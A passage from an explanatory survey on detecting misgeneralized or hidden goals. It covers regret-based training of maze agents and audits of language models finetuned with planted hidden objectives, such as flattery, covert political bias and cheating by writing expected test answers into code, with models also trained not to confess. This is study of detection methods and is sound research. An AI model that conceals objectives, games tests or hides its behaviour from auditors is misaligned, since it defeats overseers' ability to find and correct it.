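The adversaries were programs that kept a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them. The simpler one only replayed levels from the original mix. The other, ACCEL, also made small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, every combination of adversary and regret estimate prevented the failure when 1% of the levels in the mix were separating levels. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level. It then prevented the failure in all three worlds at every share of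 separating levels above zero, including 0.001%. Regret training roughly doubled the time per run, from 40 to 80 minutes in the two cheese worlds.

The exact best return is rarely available outside a toy world, so the practical estimate of regret replaced it with the highest return that any agent had achieved on the level so far in training. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent opens one, the most any agent has ever opened there. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0, so the adversary discards a level the agent most needs to train on.

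The adversary also needs separating levels to start from. If the original mix had none, ACCEL could succeed only if its random changes could create them, for example by moving the cheese. So the designers no longer have to name the proxy, but they still have to let the right feature vary, and a goal they didn't list may involve a feature they kept fixed.

Training an agent on the mazes where its return is lowest is not a substitute for training it on the mazes where its regret is highest, because an adversary that minimizes return can choose mazes in which no agent could reach the cheese. Agents trained against such an adversary did not become capable on any levels.

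All of these methods also assume that the reward is correct on the rare levels. If the designers aren't sure what the agent should do when the coin isn't at the end of the level, more training on those levels may teach it another wrong goal. The retrained agent is a new network, so it needs testing again. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured only behavior, so their results don't show whether regret training changes the network's representations or only how it uses them.

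### Hidden objectives in language models

A language model could have far more goals than anyone can list. Researchers therefore plant an objective through finetuning (further training on chosen texts) and test whether an investigator who hasn't been told what it is can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game of this kind, three of four human teams detected a hidden objective to exploit flaws in the reward.

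Minder and colleagues looked for planted training by comparing a model before and after finetuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first five words or word fragments. This resembles a contrast pair, except that the network changes instead of the input. They turned the average difference into words by inserting it into a prompt and reading the model's predictions. They also added it to the finetuned model's activations and read the text the model produced. They then gave both results to a GPT-5 agent acting as investigator, which could also question the two models.

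Across 33 finetuned models, the agent with the activation results identified at least the broad objective in 91% of cases after five questions. The best agent without them did so in 39% of cases after fifty questions. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, and the agent with the activation results found this without asking the model any questions.

As a check, the researchers replaced the finetuned model's activations along the difference with those of the earlier model. The finetuned model then predicted its finetuning texts less well, while the same replacement along the natural random differences described above had almost no effect. But the trace seems to come from training on one narrow subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged a grade above 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, and ordinary chat training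 left little or no trace. A goal that develops during a long and varied training run may be much harder to read.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, look for features that a model has and reference models lack. They train one sparse autoencoder on four reference models together and use its features to reconstruct the activations of a fifth. A second autoencoder learns features only from what the first could not reconstruct. They planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting a fictional dessert brand and advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the top-ranked feature corresponded to the planted objective. They also tried two standard alternatives on one of the two models, and both failed.

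Wu and Che treat the automatically generated names of features as hypotheses to be tested. Their edit cut the rate of the planted behavior to zero in every case. The rate stayed at zero on matched harmless prompts, which shows that the edit didn't introduce the behavior on those prompts but is weaker evidence about whether it damaged other abilities.

They also examined Qwen-2.5 without planting anything in it, and found a group of features related to emergency powers and restrictions on the media during unrest. Strengthening or weakening the group changed how often the model framed answers in terms of law and order, but did not affect its answers to 100 unrelated prompts. There is no known answer to check this finding against. The method would also miss an unwanted goal shared by all the reference models, because the first autoencoder would reconstruct it and leave nothing for the second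 to find.

*AuditBench* is a broader and less encouraging comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or quietly favoring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent had 16 attempts to identify each model's behavior with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses per attempt.

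| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus another model that writes varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a steering vector meant to make the target honest | 22.3% |

The steering vector did harm partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator. On average, tools that read or edit activations helped only with the models that were easiest to audit, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points.

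A sparse autoencoder helped in one case, raising detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, although prompting tools detected it in 15. In another case, it found features about the input and output formats of programming contests in a model that cheated by writing the expected test answers into its code. The investigator had this clue but asked general questions about coding puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one. The maze team had the same problem on a smaller scale.

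These results probably differ from the 91% that Minder and colleagues report because their investigator could compare the finished model with the model from before finetuning, while the *AuditBench* tools worked on the finished model alone. A developer auditing its own model usually has earlier versions, so it could make the same comparison.

Finding hidden information is easier than finding a goal. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model that gave hints about a secret word, "smile", without saying it. One autoencoder feature for the word was strongly active throughout. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports reading the user's gender from the activations of a model that refused to reveal it. As with the cheese channels, knowing what a model represents doesn't show what it is trying to do.

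A language agent can also state its reasoning or report its own objectives, which an agent without language can't do. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to give such reports of their objectives. Both kinds of statement are further, though imperfect, evidence of the agent's goal.

Each finetuned model in these studies had one planted objective, which the researchers knew. Training never rewarded two objectives equally, so the studies don't test whether an investigator could tell which of two such objectives a language model had learned.
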